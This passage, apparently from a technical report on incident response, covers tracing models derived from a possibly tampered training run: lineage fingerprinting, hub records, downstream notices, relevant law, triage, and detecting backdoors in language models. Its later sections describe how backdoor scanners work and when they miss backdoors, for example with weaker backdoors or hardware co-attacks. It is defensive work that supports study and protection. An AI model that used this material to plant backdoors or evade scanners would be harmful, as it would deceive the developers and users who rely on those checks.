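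In the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts revealed fainter resemblances, some of which came from similar training rather than descent.

The choice of controls matters more. With only four controls picked at random from that collection, precision fell below 10%. If $g$ generates code and none of the controls do, any other coding model will look like $g$'s parent.

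The team identified some true parents from models' names or from the similarity of their weights. Their collections may therefore leave out heavily altered descendants, which would overstate recall.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested the method on 770 pairs from 56 public models. When every model received plain text, the method scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 98.8% of the time. This fell to 55.6% when chat models received prompts in their usual chat format and the others received plain text. Guessing would give 50%. An investigator who can reach a model only through a chat product should therefore not rely on this test.

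Their own method, Stemma, avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the suspected parent gets wrong confidently, consistently and in ways that unrelated models rarely do. It then checks whether the model of unknown origin makes the same mistakes. In one example, a chat model built on a Qwen base gave the same wrong answer as its base on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated Qwen model did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. At a setting that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs.

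The retest also shows why an investigator should be cautious about results that a method's inventors report. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that its method, LLMPrint, detected 64 of 70 models merged from a Llama model and others, but in the Stemma team's default test it scored 0.516, barely better than guessing.

#### Using the order of the training data

An operator who kept the order of the suspected parent's training data can use a more specific test, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and their descendants inherit this pattern. The operator measures the probability that the unexplained model assigns to each of a sample of the parent's training examples, then checks whether it tends to be higher for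 later examples. If the operator shuffled the data before training the parent, an unrelated model should show no such trend, even if it trained on the same examples in a different order.

The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a trend this strong in an unrelated model was at most one in 100 million. The test also showed that one widely used Pythia model had apparently been trained on a different dataset version than its label stated.

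This test identifies a particular training run. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of origin, because two models trained separately on similar data can agree with each other more than a parent agrees with its child. The test needs many queries and works best if the unexplained model's interface gives the probability of each token. Being able to run it is another reason to save the random seed and dataset position with every checkpoint.

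### Why many matches will be false

Suppose an operator has 1,000 models without records, 20 of which descend from a compromised one. The operator uses a test whose performance is close to Stemma's, with 85% recall and false matches for 1% of unrelated models.

| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Unrelated models | about 10 | about 970 | 980 |
| Total | about 27 | about 973 | 1,000 |

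More than a third of the matches are false, even though the test is wrong about only 1% of unrelated models, because there are 980 unrelated models and only 20 descendants. Reported precision therefore depends on the mix of models tested. In Cisco's benchmark, half the pairs were related and precision was 98.1%. With the same error rates, Cisco's kit would find 19 of these 20 descendants and produce about 18 false matches, so its precision would be just over 50%.

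Testing the 1,000 models against five unrelated suspect parents would produce about 50 false matches. The operator can reduce the number of false matches by ruling out impossible parents first.

The investigator should examine the 27 matches first, but should not clear the other 973, which include three descendants. A model without a match has about a 0.3% chance of being a descendant, compared with 2% before the test. Repeating the test on the 27 and keeping only those that match twice would remove most of the false matches if the errors were independent, but it would also lose two or three more descendants. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same similarity in training data can cause false matches in two tests that both compare outputs.

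The operator should test each of these methods on models with recorded parents, including separate runs of the same recipe, before relying on it.

### Which links the tests miss

| Link | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or quantisation | Usually finds it | Often finds it, if the prompt format suits the test |
| Merging | Usually finds it, and may show which parts came from the suspect | Results vary between tests |
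| Separately stored adapter | The adapter file has no base weights to compare | Possible once someone loads the adapter onto a base model |
| Distillation | Misses it if the student started from other weights | Sometimes finds it |
| Training on generated data | Misses it if the models started from different weights | Unreliable |
| Training against a reward model | Misses the reward model | Unlikely to find it |
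| Heavy retraining | Often survives long training, but may fail if someone also changes the model's size or vocabulary | Gets weaker as behaviour changes |
| Deliberate disguise | Shuffling defeats simple tests, though some newer ones withstand it | The person hiding the model can alter its answers |

The most serious gap is in links between models that pass on data or a training signal but no weights. To trace these links, an operator needs storage and network logs. A log showing that a job repeatedly queried the suspect model while writing a dataset is much better evidence than the two models giving similar answers.

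Deliberate disguise of a model's origin is less of a concern inside an organisation, where most records are missing because someone was careless. It matters more if an intruder planted the model, or if another company has a reason to deny using it. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor the Stemma team tested their methods on models altered to evade them. However, evasion may make a model less capable. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, the three Pythia descendants with the weakest traces of their parent's training order had also become much worse at predicting text.

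### Why a match rarely identifies the checkpoint

A match shows that two models are related, but usually not how. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, two models fine-tuned separately from the same base match each other, although neither descends from the other. Chang, Shah and colleagues could not tell parent from child by similarity alone, and relied on NVIDIA's documentation to identify the parent.

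An investigator needs to know which checkpoint the child came from to apply the exposure window. In the 12-model example, F1 would strongly match the compromised run B1, but it is clean because it came from the 1 March checkpoint. A test that finds every relative of B1 would also flag B0 and Q0, both of which predate the intrusion.

Nikolić and colleagues' test can fail if the investigator enters several checkpoints of one run as possible parents. The checkpoints' outputs may all match the child's almost equally often, and the test then reports no match because none is clearly ahead of the rest. The investigator should enter one checkpoint per run to identify the run, then use other methods to look for the checkpoint.

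With the weights of both the child and the saved checkpoints, there are several ways to do this:

- **Repeat a mechanical step.** If the child is a quantised or merged model, the operator can apply the same software and settings to each checkpoint and look for an identical hash.
- **Look for unchanged weights.** Engineers sometimes leave part of a model fixed during fine-tuning. Those weights will be identical to the ones in the true parent, and will probably differ from those in other checkpoints if the original run was still updating them.
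- **Subtract each checkpoint from the child.** If an engineer trained a LoRA adapter and then added it to the base model's weights, the difference from the true parent has an unusually simple mathematical structure (a low rank), apart from rounding. The difference from any other checkpoint also includes whatever the original run changed in between, so it is normally more complicated.
- **Measure the distance.** After light fine-tuning, the nearest checkpoint is often the parent. This is weaker evidence, because neighbouring checkpoints can be very similar, and training on similar data may move the child towards a later one.

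The order of the training data might also help show when a model was copied from the run. A model copied on 1 March was not trained on the examples the run used from 2 March onward, so it should show no memorization of them. An operator would need to test this first on models derived from known checkpoints, because the effect of data order is faint and measuring it over a single day's data would take many more queries.

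If none of this identifies the checkpoint, the investigator should record a possible link from every checkpoint that existed when the child's training began.

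## Tracing derived models held by other organisations

Suppose the operator in the 12-model example had published F2 on a public model hub before discovering the intrusion. A hobbyist quantised it and uploaded the copy under a new name, a software company fine-tuned it and sold the result to hospitals, and another developer used it to generate training data for a new model. None of the resulting models is in the operator's registry. The hospitals know which company they bought from but may never have heard of F2, so they might not realise that a public warning about F2 applies to their model.

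The operator knows which models are suspect but not who built on them, and the outside users who did so don't know that their base model is suspect. Comparing weights or outputs can test a particular model, but someone has to find that model first, which is hard when it is private. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that companies and research labs privately hold many more models than public repositories contain.

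Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The true shares could be lower, because fewer than one in ten invitees took part and respondents may care more about documentation than most.

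### What a model hub records about parents

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, anyone who publishes a derived model can name its parent in a field called `base_model`, or list several parents for a merge. The site labels the derived model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge, and lets visitors list the models whose uploaders named a given parent. The operator could therefore look up F2's children, then each child's children, much as it searches its own lineage graph.

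The links are weaker than those in a good internal registry because the field holds only the parent's name on the hub, with no hash or commit. An entry of "B1" therefore doesn't show whether a model descends from the clean 1 March checkpoint or the compromised final version. Creation dates help a little, because a model uploaded before B1's exposure window cannot descend from the compromised version unless its owner has since replaced the weights.

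None of the four labels covers a reward model, a model distilled from another, or a model trained on another's outputs, so a search through this field will mostly find descendants that inherited weights. In the 12-model example, such a search missed a third of the affected models even though the records were otherwise perfect.

### How much of the family tree is missing

Most models on the hub don't name a parent. Horwitz and colleagues reported that under 30% did in early 2025, when the hub had about 1.5 million models. The share has not improved since. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched several other fields as well as `base_model` and found a usable parent link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models (29.4%) in February 2026.

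Some models that list no parent were trained from scratch, but nobody knows how many. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2.75 million repositories in March 2026 and found no lineage information for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth, which suggests that parents go unrecorded even among models people rely on. For models below the 40th percentile in downloads, the missing share was consistently above 88%. Some existing entries are also unreliable, because users often copy them from other repositories or edit them in ways that break the true lineage.

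Sometimes the parent is known but the type of derivation is not. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that predict the missing type from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. For example, a quantised copy tends to gain settings that its parent lacked. The predictions raised the number of lineage chains with traceable derivation types from 31,795 to 131,788. They are useful for deciding which models to examine first, but an investigator who follows every type of link by default does not need them. The method does not identify a missing parent, which hinders tracing much more than a missing type does.

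#### How far the descendants spread

The recorded links are enough to show how large a family can become. Wei and colleagues counted about 270,000 adapters, 244,000 fine-tuned models, 125,000 quantised copies and 14,000 merges. A small minority of models have a great many descendants, while most have few or none.

The largest connected group in their network has 299,490 models. Links count in either direction, so a compromised model in the group would not necessarily affect all the others. Two unrelated base models end up in the same group if somebody builds a model from descendants of both. This group includes GPT-2 and BERT, though neither descends from the other. To find the models that a compromised model could affect, an investigator should follow links only from parent to child.

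*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees across 1.86 million models, with some lines nearly 40 generations deep. A more ordinary case is an IBM model, Granite 3.1, which has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only 18 are its direct children, so if IBM warned only the owners of those 18, it would miss the other 128.

Each generation of derived models also has less documentation than the last. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards labelled as automatically generated. The models furthest from the source therefore tend to have the least information about where they came from, and their owners are the least likely to hear about a problem.

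Software can generate a bill of materials from these pages and check that the file is valid, but it cannot add a parent or dataset that the uploader never mentioned. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill contained all the fields that the format requires, but only 39% listed a dataset, and the average completeness score was 54 out of 100.

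#### Models that leave no weights behind

Some of the missing links are in other documents. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a tool that uses an AI agent to read a model's technical reports, dataset pages and code, then does the same for every earlier model it finds. It looks for models that generated, rewrote, filtered or judged training data, as well as those that supplied weights. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, each supported by a passage in an official source.

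Some chains were eight steps long. In one, a dataset used to train SmolLM3 had passed through a filter trained with the help of a Llama model. In another case, the developers of Olmo 3 used the same Qwen model to generate examples for one stage of training and to judge answers in a later one. If someone had tampered with that Qwen model, the damage could have reached Olmo 3 by either route, although Olmo 3 has none of its weights. Even the models' developers did not know about several of the dependencies.

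When a report gives only a vague model name, such as "Olmo 3 32B", ModSleuth attaches the link to that family and size instead of selecting a release that the report doesn't specify. An investigator can treat such an entry as a possible link from every matching release.

ModSleuth traces a model back to its ancestors, but a producer with a compromised model needs to find its descendants. To do that, somebody would have to run ModSleuth on many releases and combine the results. Even then, the search would find only dependencies that developers had disclosed, so a model with no recorded dependencies may still have some.

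### Public warnings and continued use

A warning on a hub does not stop people using a model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged, many because loading the model file could run hidden code. More than a fifth (3,757) still appeared in the code of at least one public project. The study also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 hosted applications connected with flagged models.

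One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications, and developers had fine-tuned at least 24 models from it. Five of the repositories shipped container images that included it.

Some of these projects may be abandoned, and a file with an unsafe format is not necessarily malicious. But the count of derivatives is probably too low, because it depends on the `base_model` field, which most uploaders leave blank. The researchers found no sign in the code patterns they examined that developers had checked where a model came from. A notice that a producer posts on the model's page may therefore not reach the people who already have copies.

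### Signing models on the hub

If hubs signed every upload, users could at least tell exactly which file they had. In 2025 Google and OpenSSF tried this with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. Uploaders submitted their models as usual, and Kaggle used Sigstore to sign each model under the uploader's identity. Kaggle then checked the signature and displayed the result, and users could repeat the check themselves.

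Uploaders had nothing extra to do, which matters because most of them leave the site's optional fields blank. The signature makes it harder to publish a model under a false name, because the site's access controls determine who can sign for an organisation such as Meta.

A signature made at upload, like other signatures, would not show that F2 was sound. It also would not identify F2's parents or descendants. Each later uploader would sign their own file, and tracing that file back to F2 would still depend on whether the uploader had declared the link.

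An SLSA statement can identify a parent model by its hash, even if another organisation made that model, so the hospitals' supplier could write a statement that names F2. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent lineage across organisations, but the formats are less of an obstacle than this suggests. The difficulty is getting the supplier to write the statement and share it.

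### LAION-5B and its unknown descendants

LAION-5B, a dataset released in 2022, contained links to more than five billion captioned images on other websites, and anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, with 1,008 identified instances according to Cesarano and Monperrus. The dataset's creators took it offline. The observatory also recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models without safety measures that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on data from LAION-5B.

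Following that recommendation required a list of the affected models, and none existed. Developers had trained models on the full dataset, filtered versions and small selections, and other people had then fine-tuned and merged those models. No record connected the dataset to all of the resulting models.

Datasets are still poorly linked to the models trained on them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined every Hugging Face model with at least one "like" in August 2025, along with those models' ancestors, for a total of 152,246 models. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to a training dataset, even when they counted datasets that only an ancestor had declared. They could match 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names they collected to a dataset on the site. Withdrawing a dataset does not remove existing copies. Wang and colleagues noted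 in 2024 that a collection of face photographs with known ethical problems still had over 3,000 downloads in a month on platforms such as Hugging Face.

The problem was discovered long after people had built on the dataset, and they had no obligation to tell its creators what they had made. An operator with a compromised cluster would face much the same difficulty in tracing derived models held by other organisations.

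The LAION-5B case differs from a cluster compromise in two ways. It had no exposure window, because the dataset linked to the illegal images from the start. Each image was also a separate item, so someone with the list of illegal images could check whether a given selection included any. The pathology model PLIP, for example, used 32,000 images from the dataset. If those were a random sample and the dataset had only 1,008 illegal images, the chance that PLIP's selection included at least one would be about 0.6%. PLIP still belongs in the affected set, but checking its image list could show whether it included any illegal images. An operator whose cluster was compromised may have no list of what the intruder changed.

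The harm also differed from that of a compromise, where the main concern is how the model might behave. Possessing and spreading the images is a serious crime and injures the children in them, whether or not a model trained on them behaves badly.

Finally, the same links could lead to different images at different times, because website owners could change or delete the images. Two developers who each recorded "LAION-5B" may not have trained on the same data. Only hashes of the downloaded images would show what each developer used.

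### How to notify outside users

A useful notice lets people the operator doesn't know work out whether their models are affected. The example below is for the 12-model case and assumes that the operator had published several of the models and later discovered that the intruder arrived on 28 February instead of 3 March.

```
notice        2026-03, revision 2, signed 27 March 2026
replaces      revision 1, 19 March 2026
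status        possible tampering; no damage confirmed
affected      example/f2   commit 41c9…   weights sha256:8ae2…
              example/q1   commit d07b…   weights sha256:52fd…
              example/f1   commit 93e0…   weights sha256:c6b4…   (added)
not affected  example/b0   commit 1f6a…   weights sha256:07d3…
window        28 February to 17 March 2026 (previously from 3 March)
downloads     hub files unchanged since upload: all download dates affected
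hosted use    "support-chat" ran on F2 from 14 to 18 March
also check    fine-tuned, merged and quantised models; adapters; distilled
              models; models trained on outputs from a listed model;
              models trained with a listed model as judge
for now       do not build on these models; keep your copies and records
next update   by 3 April 2026
```

A matching hash proves that a user has one of the listed files. A user whose hash doesn't match may still have an affected model, because converting the file to another format or training the model further changes the hash. The notice therefore also includes names and commits, along with a request that users check what their models came from.

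The notice has to distinguish the exposure window from the period when people may have downloaded a bad file. The intruder damaged F2's parent before the operator published F2, so every copy of F2 is suspect, whether someone downloaded it in March or in June. If the intruder had instead stolen the operator's hub password and replaced a clean file with a bad one for two days, only downloads from those two days would be suspect.

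Customers who used F2 through an online service never had its weights, so they cannot check a hash. To find any training data they generated with it, they need to know which service used F2 and when. The operator can tell them only if it kept a record of which checkpoint each product name referred to on each date. The notice should mention generated data explicitly, because many people who trained on F2's answers would not think of their model as a descendant of F2.

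The "not affected" line saves other users unnecessary work, as LiteLLM's list of clean releases did. It also makes later corrections more important, because anyone who read the first revision would have concluded that F1 was safe. The second revision therefore has to reach the same people and include what changed and why. Numbered revisions at one permanent address would avoid the confusion that differing time ranges like LiteLLM's could cause.

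The operator should sign the notice with a key that was never in the compromised environment. Otherwise, an intruder who still has access could publish a false all-clear.

#### Reaching the right people

The operator can write directly to paying customers and to anyone who had to register before downloading. To find other users, it can search the hub for models declared as derived from the affected one and contact their owners, search public code for the model's name, and ask the hub to look for identical files under other names. It can also use Hugging Face's `new_version` field to link to a replacement from the old model's page, but only people who visit the page will see the link.

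If the operator relies on each recipient to forward a warning, it often won't reach the owners of distant descendants. Suppose 70% of developers forward a warning to their own users. The owner of a model five generations below F2 gets the warning only if all four developers in between forward it, which has a 24% chance of happening. The operator should therefore directly contact the owners of every descendant it can find.

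A model hub is better placed than any one producer to trace derived models, because it has the files and a contact for every uploader. Wang and colleagues hoped to integrate their unified model records, and the automatic warnings based on them, with Hugging Face and Kaggle, but someone would still need to record the links between base models and the models derived from them.

### Disclosure and trade secrets

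Companies have reasons to keep secret which datasets and teacher models they used to train a model. Competitors would learn from a list of them how the company trains, and the list may also reveal that the company broke a licence. Mercor's customers had a similar worry after its breach.

The producer can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the list of suspect hashes for each recipient to compare with its own private records. The hospitals' supplier could then discover that it had used F2 and not have to tell the operator, its competitors or the public. The private records in Wang and colleagues' system would suit this arrangement, and the team said it did not aim to force developers of closed models to reveal proprietary details.

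The producer does not need to publish details of models that never left the company, the name of the cluster, or the intruder's method. It should also leave out hashes of secret datasets. A hash does not reveal a file's contents, but anyone who already has the same file can use the hash to confirm that the company trained on it.

The hospitals still have to trust that their supplier checked. The supplier could give them a limited signed statement, such as "no recorded ancestor of this model is on revision 2 of the notice". This reveals nothing else about the model's origin, and it lets the hospitals hold the supplier accountable if it turns out to be false. The supplier should also state whether its records cover teachers, reward models and generated data, because a statement about weights alone would miss a compromise that reached the model through any of these.

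Several research systems could make such statements harder to fake. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which signs a bill of materials during training, and Laminator, which uses secure hardware to produce model "property cards" that outsiders can verify. An independent auditor could also read the full record and confirm the one fact a customer needs. All of these approaches depend on someone having kept a good record before the incident.

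The operator can also have a legitimate reason to keep the compromise secret for a short time, for instance if an early announcement would warn an intruder who still has access. But the longer it waits, the more time other developers have to build on the suspect model. The operator can privately tell its largest customers to stop deriving new models before it is ready to explain why.

### What official guidance and law require

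Official texts mostly call for developers to document their models or report serious incidents, and a company could do both without looking for models derived from its own.

The guidance is voluntary. NIST's practice PS.3.2 and the G7's minimum elements for AI bills of materials, both described earlier, concern what a developer should record. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including those of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published joint advice on securing AI data. It recommends tracking where training data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. Following it would help an operator trace an incident, but recording the origin of data does not identify everyone who used a model.

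#### The EU AI Act

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date technical documentation, including on the training process and the provenance of the training data, and give it to regulators on request. The provider must also give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, subject to protection for trade secrets. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk" under the Act, so the duties don't cover a large share of the models on Hugging Face.

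A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, and its documentation may then be limited to the modification. That documentation records how the modified model was derived from the original, but the company does not have to send it to the original model's developer.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and to report serious incidents to regulators. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that may have damaged a model but has not yet caused such harm might not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers is broader, and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

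Article 20 comes closest to a duty to warn users. It is part of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which take effect later than those for general-purpose models. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the hospitals' software counted as high-risk, its supplier might have to warn them. Under Article 20, the operator would not have to search for other models derived from F2.

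#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so developers would usually not have to report a suspected backdoor on that ground if nobody has triggered it.

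New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. In both states the report goes to the government, and a developer could file it on time without contacting any downstream users.

| Text | What to document | Whom to tell about a problem | Duty to trace descendants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and G7 guidance (voluntary) | Provenance and components | Does not set a reporting deadline | No |
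| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training process and data provenance, with an open-source exemption | Regulators, for serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and logs | Distributors and, where applicable, users of a system that breaks the rules | No, only to warn about that system |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, for large developers | The state, within 15 days | No |
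| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework | The state, within 72 hours | No |

A customer who wants more than this has to ask for it in a contract. The hospitals could require their supplier to keep a record of every ancestor model, check it against new notices, and tell them within a few days if an ancestor becomes suspect. The supplier would then have a reason to ask the same of whoever provides its base models.

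## Deciding what to do with each affected model

After the search, the operator in the 12-model example has nine models that may be damaged and no proof that any of them is. Examining them could take weeks, and some are in daily use. The operator needs to decide quickly whether each model can keep running. The decision to clear, replace or retire it can take longer.

| Choice | What the operator does | When it makes sense |
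|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Stops all use and locks the files | A backdoor could do serious harm |
| Restrict | Keeps the model running with fewer permissions or users | The service can't stop, and the limits remove most of the possible harm |
| Watch | Keeps the model running and logs what it does | Even a working backdoor could do little |
| Roll back | Returns to an earlier version | A clean earlier version exists and is good enough |
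| Rebuild | Repeats the work from the last clean point | People need the model and nobody can clear it |
| Clear | Returns the model to normal use | Evidence rules out the tampering |

A model that the operator suspends, restricts or watches stays in the affected set. Whatever the operator chooses, it should immediately stop anyone from deriving new models from any of the nine affected models.

NIST's guidance covers these decisions under RV.2.2, a high-priority practice. Booth and colleagues recommend that developers consider the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and set criteria for when to stop using one and when to roll back to a previous version "and its components". They also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and to continue operations by other means. The guidance gives no thresholds, so each operator has to set its own, preferably before an incident. For example,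 an operator might decide to suspend an affected model within an hour if it can run commands. The components to roll back include any adapters trained on the newer version.

Restricting a model works best when the model acts through software tools. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026) planted backdoors in three models that can serve as agents, and observe that an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. They recommend keeping credentials and production systems out of the agent's reach, and requiring approval before it runs commands, changes files or sends data out. Pogorelec (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026) reports that Microsoft also advises running the agent's code in an isolated sandbox and limiting its outbound network traffic.

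Monitoring a model is riskier, because a log of its commands may reveal a backdoor only after someone has used it. The logs are still worth keeping, because if investigators later discover the condition that triggers the backdoor, they can search past inputs to find out whether it ever occurred.

### Which models to examine first

Possible harm should decide which models the operator suspends first. The order of examination also depends on how strong each model's link to the intrusion is and how many other affected models descend from it. Suppose the nine models have these uses:

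| Model | Use | Link to the intrusion | Affected descendants | Decision on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Coding agent that can run commands | R2 scored its answers | 0 | Suspend |
| F2 | Customer service and public download | B1's weights | 3 | Switch customer service to an older model and withdraw the download |
| Q1 | Public download | F2's weights | 0 | Withdraw |
| B1 | Base for other models | Trained on C | 6 | Suspend |
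| R2 | Scoring answers in training | B1's weights | 1 | Suspend |
| A1 | Experimental adapter | Trained on C | 1 | Suspend |
| M1 | Internal document search | A1's weights | 0 | Restrict to public documents |
| S1, T1 | Experiments | F2's training signal or data | 0 | Suspend |

P1 is the most urgent model to suspend, although its link to the intrusion is indirect. B1 is the best model to examine first because it was directly exposed and six others are affected only through it. Clearing B1 would also clear those six, and clearing A1 would also clear M1.

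If B1 can't be cleared, the next models to examine are P1, because it could do the most harm, and F2, because outsiders have copies. Experiments that nobody needs can wait.

### What evidence can clear a model

Three kinds of evidence are strong enough to clear a model.

**A matching hash.** B0 is clear if its file still matches the hash that the operator recorded outside C before the intrusion.

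An operator can clear a model by proving that its training run did not use the suspect component. The proof must come from a system that the intruder could not edit. Suppose investigators establish that the intruder controlled only some of C's machines, and never its storage or scheduler. The operator can then clear A1 if the scheduler's records and network logs show that it trained entirely on other machines. If the suspect component is a container image, a record showing that the job loaded an image with a different hash would be enough.

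Repeating a deterministic step can clear a model. Suppose someone had quantised B0 on C on 5 March. The operator could repeat the conversion on a clean machine with a verified copy of B0 and trusted software. If the result had the same hash as the quantised copy, the operator could clear that copy. Repeating Q1's conversion would not clear Q1, because its parent F2 is still suspect. The same method works for a whole training run if engineers made it exactly repeatable and its code and data are known to be clean.

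A model that is in the affected set for several reasons needs evidence against each one. Having a second person review the evidence is sensible, particularly if the team that wants the model back collected it.

### Why ordinary evaluations are weak evidence

A backdoored model can pass an ordinary evaluation because the test is unlikely to include the condition that triggers the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the altered model scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a test of command-line tasks.

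Running more tests of the same kind does not help much. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a particular project name, a million questions that never mention it are no more likely to reveal the problem than a thousand. Evaluations are still useful for finding accidental damage and checking that a rebuilt model works.

### Methods for detecting planted behaviour

Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all models for backdoors. Scanners can find some backdoors that ordinary evaluations miss, but each scanner depends on assumptions about what the attacker did.

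#### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that does not need to know the attacker's condition or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different settings. Some of the output may repeat the poisoned training examples.
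2. Look for fragments that recur in this output.
3. Add each fragment to ordinary prompts and look for three signs that it is a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answers differ sharply from its usual ones.
4. Test the ten most suspicious fragments. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, flag the model.

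The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed reply, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The detection rate varied by model, from 67% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 100% for Phi-4-mini. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models.

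It also detected 83% of backdoored copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier detectors. ICLScan requires the user to specify what behaviour to look for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produces both false alarms and misses on models that write code.

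The scanner needs the model's files. The tests covered backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data and triggered by a fixed phrase. Microsoft advises using the scanner as part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

#### Independent tests

Other researchers have found cases where the scanner's assumptions do not hold. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised the poisoned examples. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), the scanner recovered no triggers because the model file did not contain the whole backdoor. An operator should therefore also check the machines and software that run a model.

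The broadest independent evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested many teams' detectors on models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored from clean language models. When the evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier test, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

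Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it, so the backdoor may be easier to detect in the parent model than in the fine-tuned one. An investigator should therefore scan the parent, B1, as well as the fine-tuned model, F2.

Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors and cause false alarms. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

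Some methods address cases that Microsoft's scanner does not. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs only the ability to send text to a model, so it would suit a model that another company runs. It failed entirely on one of the six model architectures in the study and produced two false alarms. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that looks for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than by exact wording. It worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

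#### Comparing a suspect model with a clean relative

An operator that kept good records has an advantage over someone examining a model they didn't train, because the operator may have a clean version to compare with the suspect one.

Haselhorst and colleagues use such a reference by training a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour, but not behaviour that those prompts never bring out. The investigator then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and reads the ones on which their internal activity differs most. These prompts may point to the attacker's condition.

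The team tested this on eight models with known backdoors, ranking 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. The top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while a random order would score about 0.02 or less. However, the team had deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the backdoors, and investigators in a real case would not know which topics to include. The method also only gives clues that a person must interpret. In the example, B0 or B1's 2 March checkpoint could serve as the trusted model.

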